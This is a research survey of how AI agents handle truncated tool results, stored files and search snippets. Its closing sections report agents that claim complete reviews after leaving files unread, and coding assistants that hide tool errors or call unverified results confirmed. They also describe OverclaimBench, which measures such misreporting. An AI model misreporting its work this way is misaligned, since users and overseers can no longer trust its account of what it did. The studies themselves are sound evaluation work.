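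Tools often limit their results without any indication. Zhao and colleagues used a Gemini Flash model to label the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that cap their results, about two in five gave no count, flag, cursor or notice. One of them lists customers from the payment company Stripe but drops the flag that Stripe's own service supplies when more customers exist. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so a search that matches two people with the same name would return both, but one that matches fourteen reports could omit four of them with no sign that they exist.

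The researchers also measured the harm in tau-bench, a customer service benchmark for agents. They added a second customer with the same name and postal code as the first, and placed the new record where the lookup would return it instead of the right one. Thirteen earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

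Changing the tool solved the problem. The new version returned no account until the user gave a street address that matched one of the two. With a truthful user who knew the address, the design made it impossible to change the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. A document tool could similarly ask for a year or committee when several reports fit the same description.

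### A report that agents left closed

Zhang and colleagues studied what agents do when a harness stores a long result in a file they can open. In the replay experiment described earlier, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when it received a table of contents instead of the simulator's report. The rest of their study explains this drop.

The simulator, PHREEQC, calculates the chemistry of water and the substances dissolved in it. Each question describes a set-up and asks for one result, such as the pH after a reaction. The four options often differ only in the last digit. The researchers ran 200 questions through the simulator and kept the 158 whose answers they could confirm. An agent had to write an input file, run the simulator and submit an answer.

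In one condition, the agent received the simulator's report directly in its context, cut to 100,000 characters if it was longer. In the other, it received the table of contents. Over all runs, the table of contents lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, although the second drop was not significant under the study's corrected test. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within a point of their usual scores.

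When given the table of contents, GPT-5.2 read no part of the report in 60% of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.4 in 42%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. The agents could still answer because PHREEQC lets a user request a second file with selected results, and they read that one instead. Zhang and colleagues call this *evidence substitution*.

In one run, GPT-5.1 reached a wrong answer this way. It had to choose the pH of pure water after the first addition of sulphuric acid from 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745.

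1. The agent wrote an input file for the simulation. It also asked for a small extra file, `sel.out`, containing the pH.
2. It ran the simulator. The harness returned the names and sizes of the new files and a 19-entry table of contents for the report. One entry, "Description of solution", pointed to line 118.
3. The agent opened `sel.out`, which gave the pH as 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

Rounded to three decimal places, 2.75065 is 2.751. The agent had cut off the last two digits instead of rounding. Line 120 of the report, two lines below the section start listed in the table of contents, gives the pH as 2.751.

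The whole report was 6,957 bytes, so it would have fitted under every default limit in the earlier comparison of harnesses, including Gumloop's 8,000 characters. Storing it saved fewer than 2,000 tokens. Across all the questions, the table of contents reduced GPT-5.2's average input by about 6%, from 65,700 tokens to 61,800.

### Where the accuracy went

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could check each run without relying on a human or a model as judge. They re-ran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and searched every tool result the agents had received. For questions with a numerical answer, they broke accuracy down as follows:

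accuracy = *p* × *s* × *c* + *u*

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent's simulation produced the right value, *s* is the share of those in which the agent then saw it, and *c* is the share of those in which it gave the right answer. The last term, *u*, covers correct answers the agent gave without seeing the value, such as lucky guesses.

For GPT-5.2 with the report in its context, *p* was 65.0%, *s* was 96.6% and *c* was 95.3%, which multiply to about 60%. With the table of contents, the figures were 62.5%, 90.7% and 82.4%, and the product fell to about 47%. The agent was almost as good at running the simulation with the table of contents as with the report. Most of the loss came after it had seen the right value, often with more digits than it needed. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) makes a related distinction between search agents answering without inspecting the evidence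 and answering wrongly after reading it.

Both versions in the replay continued from the same simulation, so differences in the agents' input files can't account for the 9.4 points. The length of the reports can't either, since accuracy among the 115 that would have fitted in the context uncut was 75.4% with the report and 65.2% with the table of contents.

A developer who looks only at final accuracy can miss the problem entirely. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in four out of ten runs and often cut off digits, but its simulations also produced the right value more often when it had the table of contents, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

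### Naming the file to trust

If the agents were simply bad at rounding, a reminder of the rules should have helped. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a rounding instruction to the table of contents. In a separate version, they told the agent that the authoritative values were in the report and that it should not answer from its own files. They also tried a hybrid that put the report in the context if it was no longer than 100,000 characters and used the table of contents otherwise. These were the results for GPT-5.2:

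| What the agent received | Report skipped | Right answer after seeing the value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of contents | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| Table of contents and rounding rule | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Table of contents and name of the file to trust | 0.0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| Report if it fitted, otherwise table of contents | 5.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| Report in the context | 0.0% | 95.3% | 67.7% |

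The rounding rule did not change which file the agent read. When the longer number lay between two options, GPT-5.2 still chose the one with the digits cut off in 17 of 25 cases, despite an explicit instruction not to. Naming the report worked because the report already gives each value at the precision of the options, so an agent can copy the value without rounding it.

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.7% when it was given the file's name, still about five points below its score with the report in context. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%, higher than with the report in context, because it kept the improvement in its simulations. The accuracy gains are less certain than the change in reading behaviour, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each had only one comparison run made alongside the new instructions. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction and ran the GPT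 models without setting a reasoning effort. They don't know why Claude Sonnet 4.6 so rarely skipped the report.

A summarising agent can make the same substitution if it keeps notes. Suppose it reads the preview of R7, writes "budget: £6 million" in a notes file and later drafts the summary from those notes. Telling it to copy figures accurately would not help, because £6 million is an accurate copy of the note. A better instruction would be to take every figure from the stored report and use the notes only to find the right passage. An agent that answers from its notes but cites the report is also citing a source it never opened.

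Reading files can also use up the steps an agent needs to answer. Gemini 3 Flash had 24 steps for each question and ran out on 80 of the 158 questions with the table of contents, compared with 33 when the report was in its context. The researchers reported this model separately because it so often gave no usable answer.

### Other results that would have fitted

Other researchers have compared delivering tool output in files with delivering it directly in the context, and their results vary. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long chat histories. The agents used either grep, which finds exact words or patterns, or vector search, which finds passages with a similar meaning. One version put the search results in the context, and the other put them in a file. The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness.

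With grep, moving the results to a file lowered accuracy in nine of the ten combinations and made no difference in the other. The average loss was 11.3 points. The largest was for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, where accuracy fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. With vector search, the same change raised accuracy in five combinations and lowered it in five, and the average hardly changed.

Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents struggle to find, open and use a file, but they did not trace individual runs to check. The difference between the search methods may come from what they return. A grep match often contains the exact date or number needed to answer the question, so showing it directly lets the model answer at once. Vector search also returns passages that are only on the same topic, and saving the results to a file keeps those passages out of the model's context until the agent looks for something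 specific.

Individual figures from this study are weak evidence. Two of the nine losses with grep were 0.9 points, the value of a single question. The paper's second experiment apparently repeated one condition from the first, in which models used grep to search the full histories and got the results in the context. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% the first time and 94.0% the second. That gap is larger than most of the losses from using files. The consistent direction across nine combinations is better evidence than the size of any one loss.

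*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) compared agents that had a database's schema in the prompt with agents that had to search for it in files. The agents needed the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns that came to about 6,000 tokens, to write queries. Using files raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.8% among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but lowered it from 72.3% to 64.6% among five open-weight models. Most of that drop came from Qwen3-32B, which lost 21.9 points, and Llama 4 Maverick, which lost 13.9. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout did about equally well either way.

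A schema is a favourable case for storing output in files, because an agent can't write a correct query without the column names, and no other file appears to contain them. The files also included an overview of the tables, which indicated where to look.

### Material too large for the context

The case for files is strongest when the material won't fit in the context. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) stored text in ordinary files and let coding agents search it with command-line tools and short programs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions to be answered from 100,000 web documents, Codex with GPT-5 answered 88.5% correctly, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 with a conventional search tool.

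The agent also did better on single long documents. It scored 11 to 13 points higher than GPT-5 reading the text directly on two sets of tasks that involve counting and combining details across documents of several hundred thousand tokens. The agent wrote programs to do the counting instead of trying to keep track of every detail. GPT-5 had to read longer documents in overlapping sections of 200,000 tokens and combine the answers. Models with million-token windows could now read most of these documents whole, which might close some of the gap.

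On LongBench, where documents averaged 188,000 tokens and most questions depended on understanding rather than counting, the scores were 61.5% with files and 61.0% without. Using files cost about 13 cents per question, compared with 43 cents without them.

The agent also did better when each web document had its own file in a folder, answering 89% of a 100-question sample correctly, compared with 83% when all the documents were in one large file. With separate files, it ran fewer searches and read selected line ranges far more often. A harness that stores fourteen council reports should therefore probably keep each one in its own file.

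In a more recent example, *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a stored log of its past actions while it plays the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The agent came within two to four points of the best earlier harness, with token costs 4.2 to 5.8 times lower.

### Results removed after the model has read them

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the clearing of old tool results with four open-weight models on two coding benchmarks. The harness replaced each cleared result with a short placeholder. One version discarded the original text, and another kept it and gave the agent a tool to recall it.

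The agents hardly ever used the tool. It was available in 64 combinations of model, benchmark, window size and strategy, and in 36 of them no agent called it. Most of the calls came from the smallest model working in the smallest window. Keeping the text available for recall made no consistent difference to accuracy, which was higher than when the text was discarded in 15 comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in three.

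Clearing the context still helped when the window was small. With a window of 32,000 tokens, methods of managing the context raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points, mainly because runs no longer failed when the window filled up. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was only 2.7 points.

A harness still has reason to keep the originals. A coding agent can usually reopen a file, and the current version is often more useful than an old tool result. But a model writing a summary needs the exact words of its source, and if it doesn't retrieve a passage that has been replaced by a placeholder, it has to rely on whatever it wrote about the passage earlier.

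### Choosing between the context and a file

The table below compares supplying material as files with putting the same material in the context. The figures for Cao and colleagues cover only the single long documents because GPT-5 received only a small sample of the larger collections.

| Study | Material | Change in accuracy with files, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulator reports, mostly under 100,000 characters | −11.3 to +0.2 |
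| Sen and colleagues, grep | Search results from chat histories | −37.9 to 0 |
| Sen and colleagues, vector search | Search results from chat histories | −11.2 to +9.5 |
| McMillan | Database schema of about 6,000 tokens | −21.9 to +7.7 |
| Cao and colleagues | Documents averaging 188,000 to 536,000 tokens | +0.5 to +12.5 |

The size of the result explains much of the pattern. Putting the result in a file helps when it would otherwise overflow the context or be mostly left out, and when the agent can use a program to search or count. It tends to reduce accuracy when the result would have fit in the context and the agent has something else to answer from, such as a preview or a file of its own. The model also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B responded very differently to having to open files.

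A sensible default is therefore the hybrid that Zhang and colleagues tested, which puts a result in the context if it fits within a generous limit and stores it otherwise. Their limit of 100,000 characters would have kept all of R7 in the context, including the approved budget. For longer documents, the harness can show a table of contents, state exactly how much is missing and tell the model to take figures from the stored text. It can also check its logs before accepting the summary and, if the model cites a report without having opened the stored copy, send the model back to read the relevant section.

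## Answering from search snippets and answering from opened pages

After a web search, a model has much the same choice as with a report stored in a file. It can open a page or answer from the snippets alone. Many models answer from the snippets, and their answers are more often out of date and more often contradict the pages they cite. This may be partly because models that skip pages make more mistakes in general.

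### What a snippet leaves out

Snippets often omit the date, or show it where a model pays it little attention. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, describe a case in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, used OpenAI's web search. They told the model that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search of PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query, and received 18 results. Without opening any of them, it replied that Chriss was president and CEO and cited an old article on paypal.com, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

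A later correction may be further down the same page or on a different page. In R7 it is on the same page, so a model that keeps reading will find it. An article written while Chriss was CEO can't include the appointment of a successor months later. Opening the article would help only if the model noticed the date and looked elsewhere.

Qualifications also get lost when a summary is based only on an abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the result was stated least strongly in the discussion section. All eight journals have the same publisher, and no person checked the ratings.

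Even careful extraction can remove necessary context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared extracts in two research systems with their source documents. The full document did not support the extract as it stood in 3.8% of cases in one system and 6.4% in the other. A model chose these extracts from text it could read, so the rates may not apply to a search engine's snippets.

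A snippet can also start after the words that reverse its meaning. If R7 said "The committee rejected a plan to spend £6 million on the sea wall", a snippet beginning at "spend" would read like a decision to go ahead. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a study of people searching online, snippets with only a "yes" answer to a yes-or-no question were about twice as common as those with only a "no". Anyone who counts snippets to decide the answer will therefore lean towards "yes", though this doesn't show that snippets drop the word "not".

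### Facts that changed after training

Walters and colleagues built their main test from 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models. The facts included new clauses in US drug labels, company revenues, athletes' transfers and deaths. An outdated answer therefore meant the model had relied on its memory or on an old source.

For 223 of the facts, the researchers saved a list of ten search results and showed every model the same list, whatever the model searched for. The list always included a page with the current value, and the models could open up to five pages. The researchers tested Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, including one model both with and without reasoning.

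| Model | Runs that opened no page | Answers with a contradicted citation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 9.4% |

A citation is contradicted when the cited page gives a different value from the answer. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of runs with OpenAI's own search, compared with 9.9% in this test. The same model can evidently read much more or less depending on the search tool and the harness.

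The researchers then pooled all seven configurations and grouped the runs by what the model had opened:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers with a contradicted citation |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 6.4% (62 of 962) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.6% (11 of 683) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% (8 of 632) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

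Outdated answers were about five times as common when the model opened no pages as when it cited a page it had opened. The models chose when to open pages, so these figures show only an association. The three configurations that skipped opening pages most often also had the highest rates of contradicted citations, so the pooled comparison partly reflects differences between models. On the other hand, if models open pages mainly for difficult questions, the table understates how much reading helps.

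Accuracy also depended on the type of question. On open questions, such as which club a player belongs to, gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-120b were almost equally accurate, at 92.0% and 92.4%. When asked to check a claim, gemma-4-31b fell to 77.2%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 93.1%. Half of those claims contained the outdated value, as in the PayPal question. A council officer who asks for a summary of "the £6 million flood budget" could mislead a model in the same way.

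The gap was largest for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 2.1% when the model cited a page it had opened, although the second figure is only one error in 48 runs. The snippets gave the player's current club for 72% of the sports facts and the old club for 70%, so a model that looked only at the search results often had both names and little to show which was newer.

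When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. In most of the outdated cases, anyone who clicked the link would have seen that something was wrong.

### Putting the page in the prompt

Walters and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether access to the page makes a difference, using 50 athletes who had changed clubs. They gave three models a claim naming each athlete's old club. In one condition the model had the usual search results and could open pages, and in another the athlete's current Wikipedia page was already in the prompt.

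| Model | Accepted the old club, with search results | Accepted the old club, with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

This is much better evidence than the pooled comparison, since each model got the same claims in both conditions. With search results, gemma-4-31b never opened a page, so all 14 of its errors came from snippets or memory. Asking the models to cite sources hardly changed the results with search. With that request, gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-20b each made 13 errors, and qwen3-8b made 16.

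The test has two weaknesses. First, every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. With no evidence, qwen3-8b accepted the old club only once in 50 attempts, fewer errors than it made with search (16) or with the page (8). Second, the Wikipedia page usually gives the player's club in its first line, so providing the page might help less with R7, where the decision comes much later.

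### Why some errors remain

Qwen3-8b still made eight errors when given the right page. Walters and colleagues investigated such cases by looking at how the models' preferences changed as they processed the text.

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer revises the model's internal state. A technique called the *logit lens* converts the state at any layer into scores for possible next words. The researchers wrote prompts that stated the player's old club, sometimes added the current Wikipedia page, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". They then measured two changes:

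- Δ_new = score of the new club with the page − its score without the page
- Δ_old = score of the old club with the page − its score without the page

At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, adding Gordon's page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96. The model answered Barcelona.

In the cases that failed, the page still raised the new club's score, but by less, and the old club's score hardly fell. For qwen3-8b, Δ_new in the upper third of layers averaged 9.46 when the model updated its answer and 3.42 when it didn't, while Δ_old averaged −7.39 and −2.41 respectively. In failures by qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club led at first and the old one overtook it in the final layers. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club led throughout.

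The page had therefore influenced the model even when the answer was wrong. The researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether the answer would change, so the result describes the errors but does not establish their cause. The prompt also named the old club as current, so the experiment is more like an agent with an outdated snippet or note in its context than one relying on memory alone.

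In another task, models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the whole question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 earlier failures.

### Rejecting an answer until the agent has read something

A model may not open the right page even when search results list it prominently. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results for two open-weight models. The models opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs. Increasing the results per search from five to 20 brought in more of the right pages, but the models opened no more of them and accuracy barely changed.

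*Locate, Judge, Read* (2026) reports a similar problem in answering questions about documents. A single agent with every tool available used no reading tool on 74% of questions. It found slightly more of the right documents than a multi-part system with a dedicated reader but gave worse answers. Removing the dedicated reader from that system did the most harm when the right document was already the top result.

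In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han tested a rule that makes the agent read. They first needed to know how many errors came from not reading, so they examined 12,000 runs on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents could search, which returned five short snippets, and could open the full passages. The researchers assigned each wrong answer to the first of these categories that fitted:

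1. *Before reading.* The agent opened nothing, or its answer appeared only in snippets, or the passages it opened covered fewer than 80% of the names in the question.
2. *After reading.* The agent opened at least one passage with supporting evidence and still answered wrongly.
3. *Failed search.* No search returned the evidence.
4. *Unclear.* None of the other categories fitted.

Of 3,807 wrong answers, 46.5% met only the first definition, 21.4% met only the second, and 11 to 13% met both. The share of errors made after reading is probably an underestimate, because one of the three question sets lacks complete records of which passages contain the evidence. Still, a large share of the errors happened before the agent had properly looked at its sources.

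Under the rule, called READ-GATE, the harness rejects an answer if the agent hasn't opened anything, and prompts it to read a promising passage. The table shows how the rule changed accuracy, in percentage points. The first three results columns are for GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning effort, and the last is for medium effort.

| Question set | Gate, runs that had skipped reading | Gate, all runs | Same text added without a read | Gate, all runs at medium effort |
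|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +14.9 | +3.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +19.9 | +5.3 | −7.4 | −7.0 |
| MuSiQue | +14.9 | +9.4 | +3.9 | −4.0 |

The gate helped most where the agent had been skipping passages. At medium effort, the agent already read more reliably, and extra reading could use up its remaining steps. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gate turned eight correct answers into wrong ones, and all eight runs had reached the step limit. The medium-effort tests used only 100 questions per set, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

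Raising the reasoning effort helped more than adding the gate. On MuSiQue, the agent scored 43.6% at low effort with the gate and 67.1% at medium effort without it. But when Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget for hidden reasoning, it skipped reading more often on all three question sets, by 42.6 percentage points on MuSiQue, and gave fewer correct answers.

A written instruction to read pages made the agent skip them less often, but accuracy didn't rise as it did with the gate. A developer who wants agents to read pages should therefore enforce this in the harness, then check whether the answers improve.

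### Whether the text or the act of reading helps

The column "same text added without a read" comes from a control. Whenever the gate would have stepped in, the harness instead added the full text of the top-ranked passage to the conversation as though the user had sent it. This recovered less than half of the gain on MuSiQue and none on the other two sets. Roh and Han conclude that choosing to read helps the agent beyond what the text itself provides.

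Their follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions weakens that conclusion somewhat. The gate raised accuracy by 8.2 points, while adding the text as a user message raised it by 4.4 and presenting it as a tool result raised it by 5.2. The text alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. The gate also included an instruction to go and read, while the user-message control added the text silently, so the instruction may explain part of the remaining difference.

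Pagadala and colleagues gave models the passages that settled each question before the models began searching. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary search by 26 points for Nemotron and 57 points for Qwen3.5. Roh and Han added only one passage, after the agent had already decided on an answer, and their questions often needed several. The two results are compatible if supplied text works best when it is complete and arrives early.

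Even then, supplying text doesn't guarantee an answer. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passages from the start but kept searching until it ran out of rounds, then returned nothing.

The gate as tested is too weak for a summary with many citations, because it lets an answer through once the agent has opened any passage. A model could open one council report and cite fourteen, so the rule would have to apply to each source. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search systems assign citations, includes such a rule in its question-answering prompt, which forbids the model to cite a snippet unless the harness has extracted and supplied the page's content. Since instructions alone worked poorly for Roh and Han, the harness should back up the rule with the log check described earlier.

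### How much of each source to show

A model that opens a page may still see only its beginning. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how many characters of each source a small model received. The model, which had four billion parameters and ran on a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, using either papers it found by searching or the papers that human experts had cited on the same question.

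| Characters shown per source | Supported claims, papers found by search | Supported claims, papers cited by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

The percentages are the share of cited claims that a small checking model judged the cited paper to support. A second checking model also found an improvement. Most of the improvement came between 400 and 800 characters, and the longer extracts added only about 235 tokens to each brief based on search results. At 1,500 characters, about 42% of cited claims still lacked support.

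The extracts always started at the beginning of the paper. The first 400 characters contain the title and perhaps the opening of the abstract, so the model may have improved mainly because it could read the rest of the abstract. Chaganti notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its position. The experiment also used only one model.

An earlier study seems to contradict this. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, asked models to summarise Chinese web search results with citations, and citation quality fell when they supplied full pages instead of snippets. These are the results for ChatGPT, in the version available in late 2023:

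| What the model received | Numbered passages | Citation F1 | Sentences their citations supported | Sentences anything in the input supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 5 | 67.8 | 75.1% | 84.7% |
| Full pages in longer passages | 11 | 58.2 | 72.2% | 88.9% |
| Full pages in shorter passages | 20 | 51.3 | 65.2% | 86.5% |

*Citation F1* combines the share of a sentence's citations that support it with the share of supporting passages that the sentence cites. With full pages instead of snippets, more of ChatGPT's sentences had support somewhere in the input, but the model more often gave them the wrong citation numbers.

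Part of the decline comes from how Deng and colleagues divided the pages. With snippets, the model chose among five numbers, one for each page, but with full pages it chose among 11 or 20, because each page became several numbered passages. Cutting the same text into shorter passages lowered citation F1 by another 6.9 points. Chaganti, by contrast, kept one label for each source however much text he showed.

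The two studies also measured different things. Chaganti's measure is closest to the share of sentences supported by their own citations. With the longer passages, that share fell by only 2.9 points for ChatGPT, but by 15.5 and 7.9 points for two smaller models that the researchers had trained on the task, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference.

The short extracts also differed. Deng and colleagues started from search snippets, and human annotators found useful information in 87% of them. Full pages added text around material that was already relevant. Chaganti's shortest extracts were the start of each paper, so longer extracts were more likely to add something the model needed. Length itself is a poor explanation, since Deng's full web pages averaged only 774 Chinese characters.

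Later work also suggests that the benefit of full text depends on how well passages are selected. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) tested five open-weight models. In artificial tests, the models made less use of evidence when it was surrounded by a lot of other text than when it appeared alone. On more realistic questions that needed several facts, they did better with the full context than with passages chosen by a search tool, which could miss one of the facts. In *CiteGuard* (2025), an agent that read whole papers was about 3% more accurate at matching citations than one that searched within them, but it used twice as many tokens.

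For R7, it makes sense to show long, continuous passages and give the whole report one source number. The harness can record the exact passage separately, so the model doesn't have to choose among dozens of labels.

### When a snippet is enough

Snippets are good for deciding what to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a search agent that saw section headings and a 25-token snippet chosen to match its question. Without the snippets, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, even though the agent made more calls. But short descriptions can make a useful source easy to miss. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), a search that covered only abstracts ranked one relevant article 54th because its abstract left out the finding that made it relevant.

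A snippet has to meet a stricter standard to serve as evidence. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes a test of whether a snippet from an unopened page supports part of an answer. The snippet must state the fact explicitly and make sense on its own. It must concern the right people, place and period, and must not be cut off or depend on a missing qualification. Titles and promising descriptions don't count. By this test, a snippet reading "a proposed budget of £6 million" supports a sentence about a proposal but not one about what the council will spend.

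How often snippets contain the current value of a fact depends heavily on the subject. In the study by Walters and colleagues, they did for 91% of facts about deaths and 90% of those about company finances, but only 8% of those about drug labels. A date of death fits in a snippet, but a new warning in a long label usually doesn't.

Reading full text can take many more tokens without clearly improving the result. *Affinage* (2026), a system that describes what genes do, normally reads only abstracts. When its developers supplied full papers for a sample of genes, it extracted 16.2% more findings but used about 15 times as many tokens in the reading stage. A model judged the finished descriptions about equally good. The developers could obtain only 46% of the papers, so the test of full text was incomplete.

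A system can also open the full page only when the snippet or abstract is inconclusive. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) checked scientific claims against abstracts first and turned to the full paper if the abstract was inconclusive. Abstracts were enough in 67% of cases, and the system scored 4.5 points higher than the best abstract-only method. The test data paired each claim with an abstract, so abstracts may be enough less often in ordinary use.

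This approach needs a model that can detect when an abstract doesn't contain enough information to settle a claim. When an abstract couldn't settle a claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the claim as supported in 34% of cases. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and labelled 33% of supported claims as undecided. The more cautious GPT-5.4 is the better choice for the first step, since its mistakes only lead to an unnecessary look at the paper.

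Applied to the flood reports, the evidence suggests the following:

| Sentence the model wants to write | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The council has published a report on flood defences." | The title is enough |
| "A March report proposed a budget of £6 million." | A snippet is enough if it gives the date, the amount and the word "proposed" |
| "The council's budget is £6 million." | The opened report, and a search for later decisions |
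| "The new wall will halve the risk of flooding." | The passage with the estimate and its conditions |
| "The report does not mention the harbour." | The whole report |

If the page won't open, the model can still use the snippet by making a narrower claim. For example, "A March report proposed £6 million" remains true even if the council later approved less.

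## How summaries overstate what was read

Models often make broader claims than the snippet or preview they received can support. On long review tasks, recent agents left at least one file entirely unread in about two thirds of runs. In most of their reports on those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention that they had left anything unread.

### From a partial reading to a broad claim

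In the flood example, the model has short extracts from three of the fourteen matching reports and the first 2,000 characters of R7. Suppose this opening also gives the age of the sea wall and describes an engineers' survey from 2019. A summary can go beyond that material in several ways:

| What goes wrong | Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a full reading after a preview | "A full review of R7 shows a budget of £6 million." | "The opening of R7, about 4% of the report, proposes a budget of £6 million." |
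| Extending a few reports to all of them | "The council's reports agree that the sea wall is the priority." | "Extracts from three of the fourteen reports name the sea wall as the priority." |
| Claiming an absence after a partial search | "No report mentions the harbour." | "Extracts from three of the fourteen reports do not mention the harbour." |
| Giving a proposal as a decision | "The council will spend £6 million." | "R7 opens with a proposal to spend £6 million." |
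| Giving an inference as a finding | "R7 found that the sea wall needs replacing." | "R7 gives the wall's age as 60 years, so it may need replacing." |
| Citing the original after reading a secondary account | "The wall has cracks along its base", citing the 2019 survey | "According to R7, a 2019 survey found cracks along the wall's base", citing R7 |

Claiming to have read all of R7 is the easiest overstatement to catch, because the harness's log shows how much of it the model received. "The reports agree" seems like a smaller claim, but it covers eleven reports that the model has no information about. Even if five of the fourteen put drainage ahead of the sea wall, three reports picked at random would all favour the wall in 84 of 364 selections, or 23%. Unlike a random pick, a search for "sea wall" probably favours reports that discuss the wall at length.

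Claiming that none of the reports discusses a subject requires even more reading. If exactly one of the fourteen reports discusses the harbour, and it is equally likely to be any of them, a model that reads three in full has a 79% chance (11 in 14) of missing it. The chance is even higher if the model reads only short extracts from three reports.

The other errors concern what the source says. The wall may well need replacing, but a reader who sees "R7 found" will think the council's engineers reached that conclusion. Giving the age and the inference separately lets the officer judge whether one follows from the other. Citing the survey sends anyone checking the claim to a document the model never saw, and if R7 exaggerated the damage, the summary attributes the exaggeration to the surveyors.

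A summary can also mislead by omission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding assistants that get errors or timeouts in their tool output and don't mention them in their summaries. If report R9 fails to open and the model summarizes the other reports without saying so, the officer will think R9 was covered, even if every sentence in the summary is true. The paper also describes assistants that report something as confirmed when the record shows they couldn't verify it, for example because they never read the output of a background task.

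### How OverclaimBench measures reading

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents misreport the extent of their work. An agent *overclaims* if its final response asserts an action or level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition does not depend on the agent's intentions or the quality of its work.

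An overclaim here is a statement about the model's work that the context contradicts, which is narrower than overstatement in general. "The council will spend £6 million" is wrong, but it isn't an overclaim because it isn't about the model's work. If a tool cuts R7 without marking the cut, "I read all of R7" isn't an overclaim either, because nothing in the context contradicts it. It becomes an overclaim once the harness adds a truncation notice.

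Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, each with planted defects for the agent to find:

| Task | Files to review | Total input, in tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
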